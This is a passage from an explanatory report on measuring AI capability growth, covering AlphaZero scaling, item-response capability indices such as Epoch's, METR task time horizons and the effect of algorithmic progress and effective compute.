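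In Connect Four, ratings rose with the logarithm of network size until players were within 10 points of a program that plays perfectly. To check whether the result depended on rating the players against each other, Neumann and Gros also tested them against deliberately weakened versions of the perfect program, and got almost the same exponent for network size. But the networks' errors in judging positions from solved games predicted their strength poorly, which is another reason not to infer performance directly from loss.

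Draws probably help explain the contrast with chess. Hex has no draws, and in Connect Four and Pentago the first player can force a win, so better play need not produce more draws. Jones's results for Hex also rose in a roughly straight line and then levelled off at perfect play. Ratings in these games therefore flattened closer to perfect play than the chess tests would suggest. But the games are also much smaller than chess, and the compute was used for training. When Jones varied the search effort of individual Hex players, their ratings followed S-curves, so a fixed program's gains from more search can shrink even in a game without draws.

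A fair comparison would measure the same kind of compute in chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces return to the board. Blass brought up Go in 2026, and a reply suggested shogi as a game in which engines should gain more, but nobody in that discussion had measured either. Dailey expected Go to have a much longer rating scale, and guessed that if the average player were rated 1,500, the best would be well over 4,000.

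More compute can make a player worse. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that AlphaZero's rating rose with network size and then fell in Checkers and in Oware, a game of capturing seeds. Reaching perfect play did not cause the fall in Oware, because other training settings produced higher ratings.

Neumann and Gros base their explanation on the theory that networks learn skills in order of frequency. In Connect Four and Pentago, the most common positions occur near the start. AlphaZero judged these most accurately in Connect Four, even though they are the hardest to calculate. In Checkers and Oware, captures gradually empty the board, so simple positions near the end also recur often. The largest Oware networks became better at these late positions and worse at openings, which matter more. During training, the largest network's error on early positions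 first fell and then rose again. Neumann and Gros present this mechanism as a hypothesis, and removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem. Still, the decline came from the training method, because stronger play was possible.

### From board games to open-ended tasks

Chess has fixed rules, a fixed board and a final result that anyone can check. Open-ended work such as software development or scientific research has no known equivalent of perfect play, and people can move on to harder problems once the current ones become easy. Jones's Hex boards are a small-scale example, since each increase in board size raised the ceiling and multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven. The ceiling in chess is therefore poor evidence that research will soon reach one, though a particular research problem may have a correct answer that can't be improved.

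On open-ended tasks, more thinking may also bring no gain for a stretch, even when results are far from the best possible. Blass imagines a game that ends after 20 moves and whose winner depends on whether the number of possible continuations 50 half-moves deep is odd or even. If this number takes 24 hours to calculate, an engine with two hours plays no better than an engine with one. A chart of its results would be as flat as a chart of perfect play. An AI system might reach a similar plateau in research if the answer depended on an experiment that nobody had done.

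An Elo rating also measures only how well a player does against other players. If two chess engines both get ten times more compute, each may play better while the difference between their ratings stays the same. In medicine or engineering, both improvements would matter, because a better drug or a stronger bridge is useful whether or not a rival has one too. A small advantage can also decide a contest even when it barely changes the quality of the work. An exponent measured in a game can therefore describe how compute changes the odds against an opponent, but not the rate of return on tasks that have no opponent.

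## Item-response capability scores

A test question can take the place of an opponent in an Elo rating system. For example, a chess puzzle can have a rating that rises when players fail to solve it and falls when they succeed. Item response theory, from educational testing, applies the same idea to exams. It infers the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, so examiners can compare students who sat different exams.

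Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this approach to put AI models and whole benchmarks on one scale. Their formula is

score = logistic(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50 per cent when C equals D. The slope is steep if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard and shallow if their difficulty varies widely. The odds of a correct answer are e^(α(C − D)), so a fixed gain in capability multiplies them by a fixed factor, as a fixed Elo lead does.

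### Linking tests through shared models

Suppose model P took only an easy test, model R took only a hard one, and model Q took both. Let the easy test have difficulty 0 and both tests a slope of 1. P scores 50 per cent on the easy test, so its capability is 0. Q scores 88 per cent on the same test, so its capability is 2. Q scores 27 per cent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 1 unit above Q's capability, at 3. R scores 73 per cent on the hard test, so its capability is 4. R is therefore 4 units above P, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that P would score 5 per cent on the hard test and R 98 per cent on the easy one (calculations for this reference).

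This example assumes that the hard test's slope is 1. If the slope were 0.5, R would be at 6, and if it were 2, R would be at 3. The order of the three models stays the same, but the distances between them change. Scores from a second model on both tests would determine the slope. If that model scored 73 per cent on the easy test and 12 per cent on the hard one, it would be 1 unit below Q, and its log-odds on the hard test would also be 1 lower than Q's, so the slope would be 1.

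Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the total squared error. The scores alone cannot fix the scale's origin or unit, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The team therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A one-unit gain in capability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer on WinoGrande by e, or about 2.72. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

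### Capability per tenfold increase in compute

The fit uses no data on training compute or release dates, so a regular relation between capability and compute cannot come from the method's assumptions about them. When Ho and colleagues plotted capability against the logarithm of training compute, they found a roughly straight line. They write it as

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute in FLOP, k is the return to compute and b reflects the quality of the training methods. To keep b constant, they estimated k separately within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe. They got 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168.

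Since ln 10 is 2.30, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units of capability, with a range of 0.28 to 0.46 across the three families. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units. With unchanged methods, closing it would take about 520 times the compute (2.7 orders of magnitude). This multiple ranges from 190 for the family with the highest k to 6,300 for the family with the lowest (calculations for this reference).

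OpenAI used far less than that. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's training compute at about a fifth of Grok 4's, which makes it about 10²⁶ FLOP, or five times GPT-4's. At the average k, a fivefold increase adds 0.27 units, about a quarter of the gap (calculation for this reference). The rest must have other causes, such as better training methods and longer reasoning before each answer, since the capability score does not correct for inference compute.

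Together, the two formulas imply that the odds of a correct answer grow as F^(αk), a power of compute, so slow gains in capability can produce fast gains on a particular test. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 1.5 on WinoGrande, where the slope is 1, and by 6.9 on a benchmark with a slope of 5 (calculations for this reference).

The estimate of k is based on little data, since each family has only four models. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low value for Llama 3.1 but found no good reason to exclude it. A fit to all models with known compute gives 0.22, which is probably too high because newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods. The team also lacked the data to test whether k changes with scale. Better algorithms might raise k instead of b, in which case they would help large models more than small ones. Forecasting over several more orders of magnitude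 of compute with 0.168 assumes that the return measured in a dozen Llama models stays constant.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same formula with more recent data and a different scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150 (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced its original fitting procedure with a Bayesian one, which gives each model a range of plausible scores. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, writes that one reason for the change was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

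Although the index has no maximum, as Epoch AI points out, each benchmark in it has a top score. If a model answered every question correctly, the formula could not determine how far above the hardest benchmark it was. The index can therefore keep measuring progress only as long as people keep writing harder tests.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in mid-November 2026, at 174 points, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record, at 169. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. Epoch AI later estimated a rise of 14 points a year starting in September 2024. Fable 5.2 came fifteen months after GPT-5 and scored 24 points higher, a rise of about 19 points a year (calculation for this reference). Bogaart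 and colleagues find Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend, but caution that it is a single data point.

One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals 24 to 29 index points, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet corresponds to 130 on the index. A tenfold increase in training compute therefore adds about 9 to 11 points. Fivefold annual growth in compute adds 6 to 8 points a year, about half the observed rise (calculations for this reference).

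The steady rise of the index does not show whether this figure is correct. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, capability rises by k ln g plus the yearly increase in b. A high return to compute with slow improvement in methods could therefore produce the same rise as a low return with fast improvement.

To separate the effect of compute from that of other improvements, researchers need the training compute of individual models, which the developers of the leading 2026 models have not published. In the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a member of the Epoch team notes that such data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. Outside estimates put Astra's training compute at about twice Grok 4's, which should add only about 3 points. Grok 4's capability of 2.51 converts to about 146 points, so Astra's actual lead is over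 20 (calculations for this reference). Either other improvements account for nearly all of that lead or the compute estimates are badly wrong. The trend in the index would look the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which is true.

### Are equal steps equally impressive?

Epoch AI describes the index as linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The formula implies only that both steps multiply the odds of success on any given benchmark by the same factor. Whether they are equally impressive depends on the choice of scale.

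The table shows a hypothetical series of models whose capability score starts at GPT-4's level and rises by 0.39 units with each tenfold increase in compute. The last column gives the models' expected scores on a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 5 (calculations for this reference).

| Compute, relative to the first model | Capability C | e^C | Expected score (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
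| 1 | 1.60 | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 7.3 | 48.4 |
| 100 | 2.37 | 10.7 | 86.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.76 | 15.8 | 97.8 |

The same models show logarithmic returns in the second column, a power law in the third and saturation in the fourth. If we measure capability by e^C instead of C, we can put its logarithm into the formula and get exactly the same predictions. The same is true of any other rescaling that keeps the models in the same order, so we cannot conclude from benchmark scores that returns to compute are "really" logarithmic.

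How well the logistic curve fits the benchmarks gives little reason to prefer Epoch AI's scale, because a different curve fits them about equally well. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, the two versions explained 86.4 and 86.8 per cent of the variation in scores. Equal steps multiply the odds equally on the S-curve, whereas they add equal numbers of percentage points on the straight line.

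People's reactions could also justify the scale, since "impressive" is a judgement, but the evidence is unfavourable. In a version of the fit that includes older models, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that many people found the second step less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress less noticeable, or that sparse data made the early scores unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that people find equal steps on the scale equally impressive.

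A third approach ties the steps to something outside the benchmarks. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete. If that relation also held outside benchmarks, equal steps would have a concrete meaning. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from index scores greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

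The spacing of the scale also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Zhu (2026) built a similar scale in *The Price of Intelligence* to measure how fast the list prices of AI models have fallen for a given level of capability. Ten benchmarks linked older models to newer ones, and Zhu flagged six of them for possible contamination (models may have seen the questions in training). Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it roughly halved the typical difference in list price associated with a fixed step in capability, which made the estimated decline in prices slower. The size of this effect depended on how Zhu treated measurement error, and it was not statistically clear under the treatment he had chosen in advance. Ho and colleagues got steadier results when they repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, with the yearly gain of the best models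 staying between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95 per cent of those fits. The choice of benchmarks may therefore affect the estimated pace of overall progress less than the estimated distances between particular models.

### Tests that are too hard or too familiar

Scores on a benchmark that nearly every model fails give little information about its difficulty. A score of 2 per cent puts a model 3.9 units below the benchmark's difficulty if the slope is 1, but only 1.9 units below if the slope is 2 (calculation for this reference). The slope becomes clear only once some models do well. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A forecaster who accepted those estimates would overestimate how long models will take to do well on the benchmarks.

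Very high scores cause a similar problem, because the position of the best models then depends on the few benchmarks that still separate them. Epoch AI estimates that going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 index points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4. The rise in the record index score from 169 to 174 should therefore raise the expected score on WeirdML from 87 to 91 per cent, but on ARC-AGI only from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent (calculations for this reference).

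A perfect score would place a model's capability infinitely far above a benchmark's difficulty, so Epoch AI changes perfect scores to 99.9 per cent before fitting. For a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9 per cent implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99 per cent would imply 44 points (calculations for this reference). Results on other benchmarks reduce the effect on a model's final score, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement score still matters.

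Developers can also raise a score by tuning a model to particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing estimated capability on benchmarks for which leading developers had published results with estimated capability on those for which they had not. It was 0.12 units higher on the first group, as much as a doubling of training compute would add (calculation for this reference). The difference was not statistically significant, and the test would miss any tuning that raised scores on both groups. Zhu's audit found that on six of nine linking benchmarks, models from different years tended to score differently even when their estimated capability was equal. Contamination would produce that pattern, but so could other changes in how developers train models.

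### One number for many skills

The index reduces each model to one number, although models with similar totals can have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall at its launch. It scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher on software engineering (167).

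Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that any capability score presupposes a theory of what capability is, and that evaluators should state theirs. One extension of the item-response model gives each test-taker several abilities, which each question weights differently, so strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. Other models assume that a task requires every relevant skill. Suppose an AI system has a 90 per cent chance of success on each of two parts of a task and a 10 per cent chance on the third. If the parts are independent and all three are required, it completes the task 8 per cent of the time. Averaging the three log-odds would predict 68 per cent (calculations for this reference).

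A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index measures four skills and includes people as test-takers. The leading models score above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning but below human experts on abstract puzzles, a difference that a single scale could not show. Estimating four skills requires extra assumptions, because only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have scores. Repeated fits produced different sets of skills until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill and that new models usually improve on their predecessors.

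Each skill may also have its own return to compute. In Zhang and colleagues' data, models of a fixed size improved greatly at mathematics, while larger models kept a clear lead on a test that depends more on factual knowledge. A single k averages over these differences, and it would change if evaluators added more tests of one skill than of another.

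## Task time horizons

A time horizon measures an AI system by the length of the tasks it can finish. Like an item-response score, it has no fixed maximum, but its units are minutes and hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation organisation METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They define a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has even odds of completing tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may finish them in a few minutes.

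### How METR measures a horizon

METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. The original set, as Ord describes it in *The Scaling Series*, had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, H is the model's 50 per cent horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals H, the success rate is one half. The same formula can be written as logistic(β(ln H − ln t)), which is the item-response formula with ln H as the model's capability and ln t as the task's difficulty. METR gets the difficulty from timing people, whereas an ordinary item-response fit infers it from the models' own scores.

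The time humans needed for a task was a good predictor of whether models would succeed at it. METR's summary of its results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that models almost always succeeded on the shortest tasks, and that they often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing any single step.

The human times are rough, because METR averages only the successful attempts and uses an estimate where nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error that multiplies every human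 time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too, so it doesn't affect the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

### From seconds to a working week

GPT-2 could manage software tasks that take a person a few seconds. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, a factor of 3.3 a year. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) later estimated a doubling every 131 days, a factor of 6.9 a year (annual factors calculated for this reference).

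That revision came partly from a larger set of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time over the same period was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. A model's estimated horizon therefore depends a good deal on which tasks METR uses.

The longest horizons are the least certain. To find the 50 per cent point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent depends on a handful of results. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate (calculation for this reference). Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached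 roughly 16 hours. METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had.

METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or a factor of ten a year.

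### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

A simple model of long tasks shows how horizons can grow this fast while scores on short questions barely move. Suppose a task has n steps that must all succeed, like the digits of a sum under strict scoring. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, the success rate is pⁿ, and setting it equal to one half gives the 50 per cent horizon in steps:

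n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

The horizon is 69 steps at 99 per cent reliability per step and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. When errors are rare, the formula is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An improvement of a tenth of a percentage point would raise the score on a test of single steps by the same small amount from any starting point, but it lengthens the horizon from 69 to 77 steps when reliability starts at 99 per cent and from 346 to 693 when it starts at 99.8 per cent (calculations for this reference).

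The same arithmetic applies to error correction. A model that errs on 1 per cent of its steps but corrects nine-tenths of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1 per cent, and so a horizon of 693 steps. Developers can therefore lengthen the horizon tenfold without making individual steps more reliable.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this reasoning on a task that requires no planning. Models received a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn, they had to look up the given words and add their values to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, so a single-step test could hardly have distinguished them, but the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns.

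The steps were not independent, though. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To test whether long inputs or earlier mistakes caused this, the researchers gave models artificial histories with varying shares of wrong totals and measured accuracy at the same late turn. Models were more likely to make an error when the history contained more errors. Using a larger model did not remove this effect, but letting models reason before answering largely did. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

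The horizon shortens considerably when errors make later errors more likely. If the error rate starts at 1 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step, the chance of success drops to one half after about 29 steps, compared with 69 at a constant 1 per cent (calculation for this reference).

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord applies the step model to METR's data by replacing steps with minutes. In his essay on the half-life of AI agents, he proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate is then

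success = 2^(−t/H),

so every additional H minutes of task length halves the chance of success. He found that this fits METR's original results well, and he takes the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can sink the whole. He leaves open whether it applies to other sets of tasks.

If Ord is right, an agent's 50 per cent horizon determines its horizon at every other level of reliability. Its 99 per cent horizon would be about one-seventieth as long, and its 80 per cent horizon just under a third as long. Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of almost 11 rather than just over 3.

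In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord himself credits Gus Hamilton with showing "pretty convincingly" that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. A common formula for a falling rate is

success = 2^(−(t/H)^κ),

which gives Ord's model when κ is 1 and a falling rate when κ is smaller. METR's logistic curve also implies a falling rate whenever β is 1 or less. The table fits both curves to the two published figures for Opus 4.5 and compares them with a constant rate (calculations for this reference).

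| Success rate | Constant rate | Falling rate (κ = 0.48) | METR's formula (β = 0.58) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 289 min | 289 min | 289 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 5.6 min | 6.7 min |
| 99% | 4.2 min | 2.5 s | 6.7 s |

The first two curves' predictions for the 99 per cent horizon differ by a factor of 100. Even the two falling-rate curves, which agree at 50 and 80 per cent, differ by a factor of 2.7. According to Ord, the 99 per cent horizons in Hamilton's analysis differ from METR's by a factor of 20, and the data do little to determine them. A recent version of the data has 228 tasks, so a 1 per cent failure rate amounts to about two tasks. A couple of tasks with ambiguous instructions or faulty tests would be enough to hide a model's real 99 per cent horizon.

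Hamilton's falling failure rate may not contradict the finding by Sinha and colleagues that models err more as a task goes on. They tested models on repeated steps of one kind, whereas Hamilton's rate comes from comparing tasks of different lengths, which may also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each task. Its 50 per cent horizon over the whole set is 3 hours and its 99 per cent horizon is 1.6 minutes, a ratio of 110 instead of the 69 that a single constant failure rate would give (calculation for this reference). The apparent failure rate falls because the model has already failed most of the harder tasks. Differences in difficulty could explain at least some of Hamilton's result, even if no model becomes less likely to fail as it works.

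Human time is also a flawed measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates the relationship between the two from data, and finds that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in log time elsewhere. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger one. An 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes lies just inside the flat range, where a slight change in success rates could move it a long way. The Decoder notes that Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50 per cent horizon, but its 80 per cent horizon was about the same as those of older models. The record may therefore greatly overstate the gain for users who need reliable results.

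### From capability scores to hours

Ho and colleagues connected their item-response scores to METR's horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60 per cent of the models that appear in both datasets, and used the rest as a check. The relation is

H = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

where C is capability and H comes out in minutes. It explained 85 per cent of the variation in log horizons. When they used individual benchmarks instead of the combined score, the median was 62 per cent.

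Capability in turn rises as k ln F, where F is training compute and the coefficient k is about 0.168 for models trained with one recipe. Putting this into the formula gives

H ∝ F^(3.69 × 0.168) = F^0.62.

Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the horizon by 4.2, with a range of 2.8 to 5.5 across the Llama families used to estimate k. The table starts at GPT-4's capability and assumes training methods stay the same (calculations for this reference).

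| Compute, relative to the first model | Capability | Horizon | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.60 | 3.8 min | |
| 10 | 1.99 | 16 min | 12 min |
| 100 | 2.37 | 65 min | 50 min |
| 1,000 | 2.76 | 4.5 h | 3.5 h |

The logarithmic returns in capability become a power law when capability is expressed as a time horizon, so each 0.39-unit gain in capability adds about 4.2 times as much working time as the one before. Fithian's result suggests that this factor is an average, too low where the difficulty curve is flat and too high elsewhere.

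GPT-6 Astra is a rough test of the conversion outside the range of the original data. It scored 19 points above GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is 0.66 to 0.79 units of capability. For that increase, the formula predicts a horizon of 34 to 56 hours (calculation for this reference), and the reported horizon of a working week is in the middle of that range. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

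Growth in training compute accounts for only part of the observed trend. If compute grew fivefold a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.7 a year, doubling every eight months. Slower compute growth would lengthen the doubling time. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, which corresponds to a 7.6-fold yearly increase in the horizon (calculations for this reference). The remaining factor of 2.8 must come from better methods, longer reasoning and other changes developers made.

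### Is a task twice as long worth twice as much?

How good the returns to compute look depends on which of these scales better tracks usefulness. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Minutes have a constant size, but they measure human labour, so the second hour of a task may differ from the first in difficulty for a model or value to a customer.

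In the discussion with Ord, Ben West points out that if people earn a constant hourly wage, a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. Value would then grow in proportion to the horizon, so doubling the horizon would justify at most doubling the cost per task. West considers this an implausible simplification. A project may be worth far more than the wages of the people who carry it out, and a model that can finish it alone also saves the work of dividing it up and checking the pieces. But a company that can easily divide a long task into short ones gains little from a longer horizon.

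The cost of each task has been rising too. Ord estimates that over seven years the number of parameters in the models behind METR's chart grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives up to 400 million times as many operations per task (calculation for this reference), while horizons grew several thousand-fold, from seconds to hours. Cheaper hardware and more efficient models have offset much of the increase, but Ord argues that nobody knows how much, because METR's chart leaves out cost. If the cost per task grows faster than the horizon, the best agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen.

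METR has since tried a measure that includes cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. An agent is cheaper than a person only below this budget. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1 per cent improvement. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5 per cent. These figures rest on a single task and a very uncertain estimate of human cost, but they show that a model with a time horizon of many hours can still be a poor substitute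 for an expert on a problem that others have already worked on thoroughly.

Horizons are shorter on everyday research work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve extended through each month's two figures puts the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and just over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months (calculation for this reference). This estimate is crude because each curve rests on only two points, but it suggests that the horizon is far shorter than a working week and is growing only somewhat more slowly than in METR's data. Success also varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved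 monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running models.

At 80 per cent success, Naam puts the horizon at about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates that convert index scores into METR horizons are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, while Naam says a specialist in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work (calculation for this reference). Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend, so a constant correction factor may not be enough.

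METR's November update suggests that weak judgement is one reason for the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a program can check the answer, so horizons measured on such tasks probably grow faster than horizons for work that can be assessed only by an expert or after several years.

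### Horizons longer than a career

A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, which is 2,000 times a 40-hour working week. A time horizon of one working week would reach that length after about eleven doublings, or a little over three years at 3.6 months per doubling (calculation for this reference). METR's method would have to change long before then, because nobody can time a person on a task that lasts a decade.

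The unit of time also becomes ambiguous at long horizons. Ho and colleagues extrapolate capability to 4.4 units by October 2028 and give the corresponding horizon as 17 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours at that level, which is 11 weeks of work around the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours (calculation for this reference), and neither matches their figure.

Evaluators could instead count a team's combined hours. Twenty people working on a piece of software for two years put in 80,000 hours, as much as one person in a forty-year career. But a team can divide the software into parts that each take a few weeks, so a system with a horizon of a month might build most of it. A scientist who spends forty years on one problem may rely at every stage on what they learned earlier, so even a large number of month-long tasks might not add up to the same result.

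A horizon can also become infinite while a model still has obvious weaknesses. A system might correct all its mistakes on 60 per cent of tasks, whatever their length, but lack some essential skill for the other 40 per cent. Its success rate would be 60 per cent at every task length, so by METR's definition its 50 per cent horizon would be infinite and its 80 per cent horizon would be zero. Beyond some point, growth in the horizon would therefore indicate little about how much more the system could do, and evaluators would learn more by finding out which tasks it still fails.

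## Better algorithms and effective compute

Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in capability if one developer used better methods, such as a better network design, training procedure or selection of text. Researchers call these improvements algorithmic progress and measure them by the compute they save. If a new method reaches last year's result with a third of the compute, training has become three times as efficient.

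Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. Suppose a developer uses five times as many operations as a year ago, with methods that are three times as efficient. Its effective compute has grown by a factor of 15, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. More operations account for 0.7 of these and better methods for 0.5 (this report's calculation). Training an equally capable model with last year's methods would have taken 15 times last year's compute.

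The multiplication works only if each gain is counted once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post whose author reports no experience of training language models, gives an example of double counting. A company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the share of peak speed it can use falls from 60 to 40 per cent. Its engineers then restore the share to 60 per cent. A count of the operations performed already includes that improvement, so multiplying by another 1.5 for algorithmic progress would count it twice. The post suggests that the fourfold yearly gain estimated by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, may include double counting of this sort.

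### Shifting the curve and bending it

Some algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor. Others reduce it by a factor that grows with scale. If the reducible loss follows a power law in compute, the first kind changes the constant in front and the second usually changes the exponent.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a bend by comparing Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They trained small models of both kinds, with at most 29 million parameters, on the same text. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, they fitted

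LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093.

Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.388 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with C FLOP. The table compares this with a hypothetical improvement that has the same effect at 10¹⁶ FLOP but only shifts the curve (calculations for this reference).

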